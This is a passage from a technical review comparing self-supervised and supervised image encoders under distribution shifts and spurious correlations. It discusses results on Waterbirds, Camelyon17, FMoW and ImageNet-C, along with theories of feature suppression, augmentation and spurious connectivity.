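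Training sets usually contain some exceptions to a spurious correlation. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and the controlled datasets in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) include 1% counterexamples, as in earlier research on spurious correlations. The models in that paper still handled spurious correlation much worse than the other shifts tested, even when several of those were combined. An imperfect correlation can therefore also greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. The CdSprites result suggests that when the correlation is imperfect, the damage is more in the head than in the encoder, though coloured ovals and hearts are far simpler than photographs.

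### Tissue scans and satellite images

Self-supervised training had a smaller advantage, or none, on the two realistic datasets. In Camelyon17, the classifier decides whether a tissue patch contains breast cancer, and the shifted scans come from a hospital absent from the training data. With refitted heads, the contrastive encoders reached 89.8% accuracy and the supervised one 86.8%. With the original heads, the gap was 1.6 points, and results on this dataset commonly vary by one to three points between training runs. SimCLR did better than the other two, with 92.7% using a refitted head and 84.4% using the original one.

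On Camelyon17, the autoencoders had the best average shift sensitivity of the three families, −0.2, and Shi and colleagues describe them as the least sensitive to shift. But with their original heads, their accuracy fell 31.5 points, from 86.7% to 55.2%, while the supervised and contrastive models lost about 11 and 10 points. Shift sensitivity excludes any loss that training a new head can recover, which was nearly all of the autoencoders' loss. They were therefore the most robust family only if a hospital can label some of its own scans, and the least robust otherwise.

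FMoW contains satellite images from different parts of the world, and the classifier must identify the type of building or land use in each one. All the FMoW figures are for the region where the model does worst. With a refitted head, the supervised model had the best shifted accuracy, 35.6% against the contrastive models' 29.6%. It also had by far the highest shift sensitivity, 37.7 points against 9.1. The supervised model had more accuracy to lose, since it started at 73.3% and the contrastive models at 38.7%.

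The supervised model also lost more accuracy in relative terms. With the original heads, it lost 61% of its starting accuracy, while the contrastive models lost 42%. Its original accuracy was therefore a worse predictor of its accuracy in the new setting, by either measure. However, it was still about six points more accurate there with either head, so it is the better choice for classifying those images.

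The contrastive models' low starting accuracy may be partly due to how they were trained. Following the *WILDS* protocol, Shi and colleagues used batches of 32 images on both realistic datasets, with 60 passes through the data on FMoW and 10 on Camelyon17. Batches this small give SimCLR only 62 negatives for each positive pair, while its inventors used thousands. Longer training with larger batches might have raised the contrastive models' accuracy on FMoW, but it might also have raised their sensitivity, since they would have had more accuracy to lose.

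Shi and colleagues also made versions of both datasets in which they controlled the correlation between place and class. For instance, keeping only the healthy tissue from one hospital and only the tumours from another correlates hospital with diagnosis. They did not change the shifted test images. With refitted heads, accuracy changed as follows.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
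|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Contrastive | 89.8 | 85.7 | 80.9 |
| | Autoencoder | 86.9 | 86.3 | 83.1 |
| | Supervised | 86.8 | 81.5 | 73.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | Contrastive | 29.6 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| | Autoencoder | 22.8 | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| | Supervised | 35.6 | 32.3 | 25.7 |

The supervised model lost the most as the correlation rose. At full correlation it was 7.5 points behind the contrastive average on Camelyon17 and 1.2 behind on FMoW (the paper's text gives these gaps as 10 and 2). The FMoW test also helps check the sensitivity figures, because removing images to create the correlation cut the supervised model's original accuracy to 38.0%, close to the contrastive models' 36.2%. Its shift sensitivity was then 12.3 points and theirs was 9.3, so the gap had shrunk from nearly 29 points to 3. The correlation had changed too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of original accuracy,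 but the result fits the view that most of the earlier gap reflected the supervised model's higher original accuracy.

Individual methods also varied widely around these averages. On Camelyon17 at full correlation, SimCLR scored 85.8%, SimSiam 82.1% and BYOL 74.8%. The 11-point gap between SimCLR and BYOL, both contrastive methods, was larger than the 7.5-point gap between the average of all three and the supervised model's 73.4%. BYOL barely beat the supervised model, and the scores of both varied by five or six points between runs. Refitting may explain some of BYOL's low score, because its new head did 2.2 points worse than its original one. With original heads, BYOL reached 77.0% and the supervised model 67.5%. Two of the autoencoders did as well as SimCLR, scoring about 86%.

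### Distorted and shuffled images

All of these models were small or briefly trained. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, from the same year, studies published ResNet-50 encoders trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers took five smaller datasets (two of tiny photographs, one of slightly larger ones, one of cars and one of aircraft) and corrupted each in six ways. Two were gamma distortions, which make a picture much brighter or darker. Two cut the picture into patches and rearranged them, and two scrambled the pixels inside each patch. Each corruption followed the same fixed rule for every image in a dataset.

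A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the training images with the most similar features, replaced the linear head. Because the whole dataset was corrupted, the classifier had corrupted examples to compare with, so the test resembles one with a refitted head. It measures how much useful information the features still carry, not how accurate a head fitted before the corruption would be.

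The two supervised encoders lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, while the nine contrastive encoders lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference. DeepCluster-v2, a contrastive method based on clustering, scored 75.2% on ImageNet and lost 36.0% on average, while a supervised encoder that scored 75.5% lost 40.7%. Within one method, though, the more accurate encoder tended to lose more. Of two MoCo-v2 encoders, the one that scored 66.4% on ImageNet lost 32.8% and the one that scored 71.1% lost 35.7%.

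The advantage also depended on the dataset. On the three general datasets, SimCLR-v2 lost almost exactly as much as the first supervised encoder, for example 31.5% each on CIFAR-10. Its 3.3-point average lead came entirely from the car and aircraft datasets, where it lost 8.2 points less. Those were also the hardest datasets, on which the supervised encoder started at only 26.8% and 40.3% accuracy. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all the weights on each dataset, the contrastive encoders still lost less, except for Barlow Twins, which did slightly worse than the supervised ones.

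Self-supervised Vision Transformers also lost less accuracy than supervised ones, but the supervised training procedure made a large difference. On CIFAR-100, the original supervised transformer (ViT) lost 49.0% of its accuracy, while DeiT, a supervised transformer with a different training procedure, lost 37.7%. The self-supervised DINO lost 33.7%. Switching from ViT to DeiT therefore reduced the loss by 11.3 points, and switching from DeiT to DINO reduced it by another 4.0. MAE, a masked autoencoder, lost the least, at 29.0%, but it was less accurate than DeiT both before corruption (53.7% against 78.2%) and on average over the six corruptions (38% against 49%).

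**Corrupted pre-training images.** The order reversed, with supervised training losing less accuracy, when the researchers corrupted the pre-training images and tested on images with the same corruption. On CIFAR-10, a supervised ResNet-18 lost 16.7% on average, while four contrastive methods lost between 20.3% (MoCo-v2) and 25.2% (DINO). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the paper reports average losses of 28.0% for MoCo-v2 and 6.65% for supervised training. The 6.65% figure seems to be an error, since the eight supervised losses in the same table average 11.0%, but both figures are well below MoCo-v2's average loss.

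The researchers suspected that the corruption was interfering with the random crops on which contrastive learning depends. In the first runs, they shuffled each picture before cropping it. A crop from a shuffled picture doesn't have the fixed arrangement of the whole, so two crops of one picture may have little structure in common. When they cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCo's average accuracy over four kinds of shuffling rose from 63.7% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% on clean images. Its relative loss fell from about 23% to 6%, slightly less than the 8% for a supervised network with the same order of operations. In these tests, contrastive training was vulnerable mainly because of how it crops images to make its training views.

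Two other changes to the pre-training data favoured contrastive learning. In one, the researchers replaced CIFAR-10 with a synthetic copy made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images like those in its training set. Averaged over three tests, the supervised network lost 7.71% and MoCo-v2 lost 0.93%. On real CIFAR-10 images, supervised accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.0% and MoCo's fell from 82.6% to 82.2%, which left MoCo more accurate than the supervised network.

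The other change made some classes rare. Both training sets had 115,000 ImageNet images, but one had classes of equal size and the other had classes ranging from 5 images to 1,280. With the unequal classes, supervised accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, with larger losses on the rare classes, while MoCo's accuracy barely changed. Training without labels should favour common classes less. But MoCo scored only 32.1%, almost 13 points below the supervised network, which had also remained more accurate on FMoW.

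### Comparisons on ImageNet itself

The standard test of ImageNet classifiers under corruption is ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, artificial weather and other damage at five strengths. Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested six contrastive ResNet-50 encoders on all 19 corruptions. They fitted the heads on clean ImageNet and didn't refit them, so the figures correspond to *S*. SwAV had the lowest average error (70.5%), followed by DINO (71.5%), and SimCLR had the highest (76.0%). At the highest strength, all six had similar, very high error rates.

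Chhipa and colleagues call SwAV and DINO relatively robust, which is true of their accuracy on corrupted images. But DINO's error was 46.8 points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, the largest increase of any method. DINO still did well on corrupted images because it had the lowest clean error, 24.7%. SwAV's error increased the least, by 41.0 points. The encoders also differed in training length, from 100 passes through ImageNet for SimSiam to 800 for DINO, so one can't attribute the ranking to the methods alone.

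The study also doesn't allow a comparison of self-supervised with supervised training, because its table reports the two on different scales. The table gives a supervised ResNet-50 a "mean corruption error" of 76.7, worse than all six contrastive encoders. Chhipa and colleagues took that number from the original ImageNet-C paper, where the measure divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network. Their own figures match plain average error rates.

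*CNS-Bench* (2025) offers a better and more recent comparison. It uses an image generator to produce 14 kinds of graded changes, and it tests ViT-B/16 transformers trained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning the self-supervised ones. Each model's score is its rise in error divided by AlexNet's, so lower is better. The standard supervised transformer scored 0.926, compared with 0.732 for MAE, 0.669 for MoCo-v3 and 0.636 for DINO. Supervised pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k gave 0.722, which is slightly better than MAE but worse than MoCo-v3 and DINO.

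The paper presents these numbers as a clear gain for self-supervision, but much of the reported advantage of self-supervised transformers depends on a weak supervised baseline. The paper's comparison of architectures also includes DeiT3, a transformer of the same size trained with a modern supervised recipe. It scored 0.610, better than every self-supervised model in the list. Improving the supervised recipe made more difference than switching to self-supervision, as it had with DeiT three years earlier.

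### Does self-supervision make a model look at the object?

A model can cope with blur and fog and still depend on backgrounds. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, measured that dependence directly. Paid workers had judged which visual features belonged to the object and which merely accompanied it, and from this Singla and colleagues derived a mask of the core region for each image. They then added noise either outside the core region, which gives the core accuracy *a<sub>C</sub>*, or inside it, which gives the spurious accuracy *a<sub>S</sub>*. A model that relies on the object should suffer more in the second case. Their measure, relative core sensitivity, divides the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with that average tolerance of noise:

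$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

A supervised ResNet-50 had a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, for an RCS of 0.46. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO had 80.8% and 60.8%, for an RCS of 0.34. MoCo-v3 and SimCLR had RCS values of 0.28 and 0.30. The self-supervised ResNets therefore relied less on the object than the supervised one, with an RCS 0.15 lower on average.

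Among transformers, self-supervision raised the average RCS by 0.10, but the size of the gain again depends on the baseline. DINO's small transformer scored 0.34, well above DeiT's 0.20 but only slightly above the 0.31 of the original ViT of that size. DeiT also shows a weakness of RCS, which depends on a small gap in accuracy when a model tolerates the noise well. DeiT's two accuracies under noise were 91.4% and 87.1%, about four points apart.

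Singla and colleagues suspected that augmentation, the random altering of training images, might explain the mixed result, but said that this needed detailed experiments. Self-supervised methods and DeiT both use augmentation heavily, and crops and colour changes can damage or remove the object. The test images came from ImageNet's training set, so most of these models had trained on them. The models may rely on the background to a different degree in new photographs.

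### Which explanations fit?

Shi and colleagues had been hopeful about self-supervision because a supervised network needs only features that predict the label, and they explain their results by the same argument. They call the supervised objective "target-driven" and self-supervised objectives "input-driven", because self-supervised networks have to represent the image itself.

The results on MNIST-CIFAR and CdSprites fit this account well. The supervised encoder kept the easy feature and lost the hard one when the two were fully correlated, but it learned both when a few examples broke the correlation, as one would expect if it learns what the labels require. These results are the best evidence for the account, though they come from artificial images.

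The autoencoder results fit this explanation less well. Reconstructing the whole image is the most input-driven objective, so autoencoders should have preserved shape best. Instead, their accuracy on CdSprites was 30 points below that of the contrastive models, and on FMoW it was the lowest of the three families. Shi and colleagues suggest that autoencoders waste capacity on fine detail. Autoencoders may also store shape in a form that a linear head can't read, which would explain why their accuracy stayed near 50% even when colour and shape were unrelated. In either case, training a model to represent its input isn't enough to produce features that a classifier can use.

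"Input-driven" describes contrastive methods only loosely, because what they learn also depends on how the designer alters the views. In the reordering experiment, moving the crop removed most of the accuracy loss, even though the pictures and the corruption stayed the same. On CdSprites, Shi and colleagues left out the usual colour changes because they also wanted to test colour classification. A contrastive encoder can also drop a useful feature when another is enough to match the views, which is known as feature suppression.

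The researchers in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* proposed a second explanation, based on how the features are spread out. With all feature vectors scaled to length one, they measured uniformity over random pairs of images:

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

Uniformity, *U*, is 0 when every image has the same features and 4 when every pair of feature vectors is at right angles. On CIFAR-10, MoCo-v2's uniformity rose towards 3 during training, while the supervised networks stayed between about 1.25 and 2.2. The features of images in the same class also moved closer together in supervised training, but spread apart in MoCo-v2. Differences between two pictures of a dog don't help a classifier label them "dog", but they may help under distribution shift.

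This account, unlike the input-driven one, has been tested directly. The researchers added a small reward for uniformity to ordinary supervised training of a ResNet-18. Accuracy stayed at 94.2% on clean images, but rose from 72.9% to 74.5% on darkened images, from 37.9% to 42.2% on images with scrambled pixels, and from 39.7% to 44.3% on images with rearranged patches. Penalising uniformity lowered accuracy on all three corruptions. Spreading out the features therefore seems to help a supervised network under these corruptions. But the experiment used one small network and one dataset of tiny images, and it didn't include a spurious correlation, so a spread-out feature space could still record the background more faithfully than the object.

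*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) describes a contrastive stage in which the two views of a bird are versions of one picture with different, artificially generated backgrounds. The encoder can't easily match them unless it ignores the background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with this stage and 89.6% when the researchers trained the classifier directly on the same generated pictures. Self-supervision helped here because matching these views trained the encoder to discard the background, which is close to the opposite of the reason Shi and colleagues gave.

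## Why do self-supervised models learn spurious features?

A self-supervised encoder trains without labels, but it can still learn a misleading cue that helps with its training task. Some researchers blame the loss, some blame the augmentations that produce the two views of each image, and others blame the shortage of training images that break the cue's correlation with the class.

### Shortcuts in pretext tasks

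The clearest cases come from the early pretext tasks, where designers such as Noroozi and Favaro found shortcuts one by one and blocked them by hand. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, automated this work with a second network, which they called a lens. The lens alters each image before the encoder receives it. The encoder learns to solve the pretext task, while the lens learns to make the encoder fail, with a penalty for every change to the pixels:

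$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - \mathrm{lens}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The method assumes that a feature that makes the task easy can be erased with a small change to the image. This is true of a small watermark but not of an animal's whole body.

To test the assumption, Minderer and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the rotation of CIFAR-10 images, after adding a small arrow to the corner of each image that revealed the rotation. A linear head fitted on the resulting features classified only 17.8% of images correctly, compared with 81.8% when the training images had no arrow. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8%. Artificial colour fringes caused a similar drop in accuracy, and the lens reversed most of that too.

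Gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. ImageNet accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.6% for the rotation task and from 37.2% to 40.9% for the jigsaw task. The lens for the rotation task concealed watermarks, but it also altered animals' heads and feet, which show which way up a picture is and help to identify the animal. A shortcut can therefore be a useful feature, so Minderer and colleagues gave features from both the altered and the original images to the linear head. When they applied the lens to SimCLR, it learned to make some of the alterations that SimCLR's designers had chosen by hand, but it didn't improve ImageNet accuracy.

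### Feature suppression

Contrastive training can also lead an encoder to learn a shortcut. If colour alone is enough to match two views of a picture, the encoder may never learn shape. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) says that an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes.

They proved that the loss itself permits this. With a very large number of negatives, SimCLR's loss becomes, up to a constant,

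$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where *x*⁺ is the other view of the same image and *x*⁻ a view of a different one. The first term is smallest when both views get the same vector. The second is smallest when the vectors of different images spread evenly over a sphere. Now suppose that colour and shape vary independently, and that each is itself a point spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Better optimisation therefore can't guarantee that an encoder learns both. The two features are independent in this proof, so suppression doesn't require a spurious correlation.

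Real colours aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so Robinson and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Likewise, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits on top, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on the digit but more on the photograph.

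These results agree with an earlier experiment by Ting Chen, Calvin Luo and Lala Li. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio models, summarises that experiment as showing that a few bits of an easy shared feature could suppress competing features or prevent the encoder from learning them at all. Suppression isn't always that complete. In the MNIST-CIFAR tests, a refitted head could still usually identify the photograph from contrastive features.

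One response is to make the training task harder by choosing negatives that the encoder can't reject by colour. Robinson and colleagues sampled negatives similar to the original image and also tried lowering the temperature τ, which gives similar pairs more weight. Shape and texture became easier to predict from the features, but colour became harder to predict.

A second proof explains the trade-off. If an image, its partner and all the negatives are red, redness doesn't help the encoder find the partner, and every encoder that minimises the loss on such batches suppresses colour. Hard negatives come close to this situation. The features the encoder has already learned no longer help it find the partner, so it has to learn new ones.

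Their remedy, implicit feature modification, keeps the original task and adds a harder one. It moves the partner's vector slightly away from the image's own vector *v* and moves each negative towards it:

$$v^+ \leftarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i^- \leftarrow v_i^- + \varepsilon v$$

This lowers the partner's similarity by ε and raises each negative's by ε. In the earlier batch of two images, with a temperature of 0.5, a partner similarity of 0.9 and negative similarities of 0.1, setting ε to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.47. The encoder trains on the average of the original and modified losses, so using the easy feature still reduces the average, but the encoder has to use other features to reduce the modified loss.

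On Trifeature, this improved how well colour, shape and texture could be read together at all three temperatures tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. That test used ordinary images, so the gain doesn't show whether the encoder would be more accurate under a distribution shift.

Robinson and colleagues call a feature suppressed if it leaves no trace in the encoder's output. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead call a feature suppressed if a linear function of the output can't reproduce it exactly. An encoder may therefore hold all the information about shape and still suppress it. This stricter definition is closer to what linear probing measures, but it counts even very small errors as suppression. Wu and colleagues propose a loss that makes variation between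 images large relative to variation between views of one image. They report that it outperformed SimCLR on simulated data and in diagnosing a rare leukaemia from blood-cell images, though the final leukaemia test had only 24 patients.

### Which features do the augmentations leave?

Whether colour works as a shortcut depends on whether both views have the same colour. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, built a theory on this point. They model an image as

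$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The signal *Mz* combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, and each pattern appears in many images. The noise ξ is much larger than the signal and different in every image. Without augmentation, the two views of an image are identical, so their shared noise is the best way to recognise them. Wen and Li proved that in this case a network with one hidden layer learns features determined almost entirely by the noise.

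Wen and Li's augmentation is a simple stand-in for cropping. It randomly assigns about half of the image's coordinates to one view and the rest to the other. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so matching it no longer helps the network. Each dictionary pattern spans many coordinates, so part of it remains recognisable in both views. The network therefore learns the patterns and ignores the noise. They call this feature decoupling, meaning that augmentation breaks the link between the views for some features and the network learns from those that remain linked.

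Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. Without augmentation, the learned features had no visible meaning. Cropping alone produced some meaningful features but left a dense mixture of colours. Adding colour distortion made edges and shapes visible.

However, the noise in this model represents spurious backgrounds poorly because it is unique to each image. Thousands of dog photographs contain grass, and two crops of one photograph will often both include some, so grass is more like one of the dictionary patterns. Feature decoupling explains why distorting colours stops an encoder from matching views by colour, but it also implies that the encoder will learn grass as a feature unless some augmentation disrupts that feature.

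*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) argues that successful augmentations don't follow the simple rule suggested by Wen and Li's principle, which is to disrupt only what the encoder should ignore. Colour helps to identify bird species, yet contrastive methods routinely distort it. If the aim were to ignore colour, researchers could simply convert all images to grey. Similarly, repeated brightening turns any picture white, so an encoder that was completely unaffected by brightness changes would have to give every picture the same features. The paper suggests that augmentation works more like dropout. It removes an easy feature from some views, so that the encoder has to learn others, but leaves it in enough views for the encoder to learn it too.

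They tested this with a viewmaker, a network that learns to produce views that are hard to match. The training images were CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a shape, digits or letters. The viewmaker often drew over these additions until they were unrecognisable. The table shows linear-head accuracy, in per cent, after training with SimCLR's standard views or with the viewmaker's.

| Added object | Photograph, standard | Photograph, viewmaker | Object, standard | Object, viewmaker |
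|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| Letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

With digits added to the photographs, the viewmaker raised accuracy over the standard views by 7.6 points on the digits and 10.5 points on the photographs. If an encoder ignores whatever the augmentation disrupts, accuracy on the digits should have fallen. The viewmaker wasn't better overall, so that doesn't explain the gains. On photographs with nothing added, it scored 84.5%, compared with 86.2% for the standard views. It also didn't help both tasks when letters were added instead of digits.

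Tamkin and colleagues also proved that in a linear model, under certain conditions, adding noise to a partly learned feature makes the next training step improve the model's other features more. This result is compatible with Wen and Li's theory if the amount of disruption matters. In Wen and Li's model, the augmentation makes the noise in the two views independent every time, while the viewmaker left the digits readable in some views.

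Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* that, for a linear model, more data can make up for poor augmentations in supervised learning but not in self-supervised learning. They added irrelevant noise to the data and varied how closely the augmentations imitated it. With enough labelled examples, a supervised model learns to ignore the noise under any augmentation, because the noise doesn't predict the labels. A self-supervised model has no labels to learn this from, so unless the augmentations vary the noise enough, the model keeps some of the noise however many images it trains on.

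An experiment on foggy CIFAR-10 images fits the theory. Heavy fog blurred the boundaries between classes much more in the features of VICReg, a method that matches views without using negatives, than in supervised features. Adding light fog to the training views made VICReg's classes easier to separate. Van Assel and colleagues also found that DINO and BYOL were considerably more robust to severe corruption than MAE, a reconstruction method. This matches the theory, which predicts that reconstruction does worse under strong noise and better under weak noise. But the theory assumes that noise is independent of the class, so its proof about supervised learning doesn't extend to a background that predicts the label.

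### Spurious connectivity

*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models a spurious background feature. If a random crop from a picture of a waterbird on a lake contains only water, the same crop could have come from a picture of a landbird on a lake. Cropping therefore connects images of different birds on the same background, and contrastive training gives connected images similar representations.

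Take four groups of equal size, in this order: landbirds on land, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. Let *r* be the weight of the connection between views in the same group, *s* between groups that share only the background, *v* between groups that share only the class, and *g* between groups that share neither. The connections form a matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} r & s & v & g \\ s & r & g & v \\ v & g & r & s \\ g & v & s & r \end{pmatrix}$$

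Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the spectral contrastive loss, a close relative of SimCLR's loss that is easier to solve. Minimising it means finding features *F* that make *FF*ᵀ as close as possible to *A*. The solution uses the eigenvectors of *A* with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. One eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same for every group and so distinguishes nothing. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) separates land from water, and (1, −1, 1, −1) separates landbirds from waterbirds. Multiplying each by *A* gives its strength:

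$$\lambda_{\text{background}} = r + s - v - g, \qquad \lambda_{\text{class}} = r + v - s - g$$

The background's strength minus the class's is 2(*s* − *v*), so the background is stronger whenever *s* exceeds *v*. With *r* = 0.70, *s* = 0.20, *v* = 0.08 and *g* = 0.02, the background has a strength of 0.80 and the class 0.56.

An encoder with room for only one of these directions would keep the background direction and lose the class direction. A larger encoder would keep both, with the backgrounds further apart than the classes. Suppose the head's training data contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The head with the widest margin adds the two cues, weighting each in proportion to its strength. For a landbird on water, the class contributes 0.56 towards the right answer and the background 0.80 towards the wrong one, so the head misclassifies it. A head trained equally on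 all four groups could use the class direction alone and make no mistakes. In this model, spurious connectivity causes errors only if the encoder is too small to keep both directions or the head's training data also contains the correlation.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the connections in real data by training a classifier to tell two groups apart and testing it on augmented images. They used its error rate to measure how often augmentation makes the groups indistinguishable. They also trained encoders from scratch on each dataset and fitted the heads on balanced data. The table gives the estimates (error rates in per cent) and the worst-group accuracies. MetaShift's classes are cats and dogs, and its spurious feature is an indoor or outdoor setting. The spurious feature is the digit's colour in Colored MNIST and the colour of lines drawn on the image in Spurious CIFAR-10.

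| Dataset | *s* | *v* | *g* | SimSiam | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 94.9 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 83.5 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 43.4 | 36.5 | 79.6 |

The estimate of *s* exceeded that of *v* on all four datasets measured, as the theory requires. Augmentation may not explain the whole gap, since two kinds of bird are harder to tell apart than land and water even in unaltered pictures. The size of the gap also doesn't predict which dataset is hardest for SimSiam. Its worst-group accuracy was highest on Colored MNIST, where the gap was widest, and lowest on MetaShift, where the gap was narrowest.

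Many of the low accuracies are probably due more to weak encoders than to spurious features. SimSiam averaged 50.7% on Waterbirds and 55.8% on MetaShift, close to the roughly 50% that guessing gives, so it had learned little about birds or pets in any group. A SimSiam encoder trained on the much larger ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 79.3% on Waterbirds.

**Resampling and LateTVG.** If the cause were a shortage of images that break the correlation, changing the group sizes should help. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this during SimSiam training by matching the group proportions of the validation data, discarding images from the larger groups, or repeating images from the smaller ones. They also tried their own method, LateTVG, which changes the encoder without resampling the images. One view of each image goes through the encoder as usual. The other goes through a copy in which many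 of the smallest weights in the last layers are set to zero, and training matches the two outputs. They expected this to remove spurious features learned in the late layers and to raise the loss on minority images, which pruning tends to affect most. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Matched | Discarded | Repeated | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
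| CelebA | 77.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 80.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 79.6 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Resampling helped on some datasets and did serious harm on others, which is evidence that group size is not the only cause. The test is imperfect, though, because discarding images leaves less training data and repeating them adds no variety. On Spurious CIFAR-10, repeating images also lowered average accuracy, from 75.0% to 57.4%.

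The gains from LateTVG are less certain than the best-setting column suggests. On Colored MNIST, MetaShift and Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies in that column are higher than the average accuracies in the same paper. On MetaShift, for example, the worst group scored 79.6% and the average was 70.1%. A model can't do better on its worst group than on average over the same test set, so the figures must come from different models or contain an error. The averages over the five best settings, which don't have this problem, show gains on four datasets, including 18 points on MetaShift, and a loss of 3.5 points on Colored MNIST.

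Measurements on the encoders' features fit the theory better for *v* than for *s*. On Waterbirds, LateTVG raised the estimate of *v* from 9.4 to 13.5 but barely changed the estimate of *s*, from 44.9 to 44.6. Pairing pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds is a more direct way to raise *v*. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* does this with generated images.

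### Images that the encoder learns slowly

*Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) attributes the learning of spurious features to the composition of the training set. Zhu, Liu and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class have the same kind of corruption, such as a particular type of noise. During SimCLR training, the representations of an image's two views became similar sooner for these typical images than for the exceptions. They argue that the typical images dominate the loss, and that the encoder can lower the loss on those images by learning the corruption and neglecting the object.

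Their remedy samples slowly learned images more often. For each image *i*, it keeps a running average *q<sub>i</sub>* of the similarity between its two views and gives the image a sampling weight of

$$h(q_i) = \max\big(0,\; q^* - \gamma\,(q_i - q^*)\big)$$

where *q*\* is a low percentile of all the averages and γ controls how strongly the method favours slow images. It doesn't require anyone to know the spurious feature.

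When 95% of the training images followed the correlation, SimCLR classified 44.1% of balanced test images correctly, and sampling by learning speed raised this to 48.0%. When 99.5% followed it, the sampling raised accuracy from 23.0% to 24.2%. The sampling helped SimCLR, Barlow Twins, SimSiam and DINO at all four correlation strengths tested, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. These gains are small compared with the 21 points that SimCLR lost as the correlation grew stronger. The choice of method mattered more than the sampling, since DINO scored 52.8% without it at the weakest correlation. The heads were also trained on the correlated images, so these figures reflect faults in both the encoder and the head.

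An image can also be slow to learn for other reasons, such as blur or ambiguity. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that removing difficult examples improved contrastive learning on several standard datasets. Zhu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, sampling slow images more often, which may help only when many of those images are slow because they break a spurious correlation.

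### Experiments that separate the explanations

The group-size and connectivity accounts differ most clearly on whether resampling should help. In the connectivity model, the background dominates even though the four groups are the same size, so balancing them shouldn't solve the problem. If Zhu and colleagues are right, giving more weight to the exceptions should help. Hamidieh and colleagues found that resampling by group was unreliable, while Zhu and colleagues found consistent gains from resampling by speed. On CelebA, the one dataset both studies used, repeating images from the smaller groups and sampling by speed both helped. Their other datasets differed, and only Hamidieh and colleagues fitted the heads on balanced data, so the disagreement remains open.

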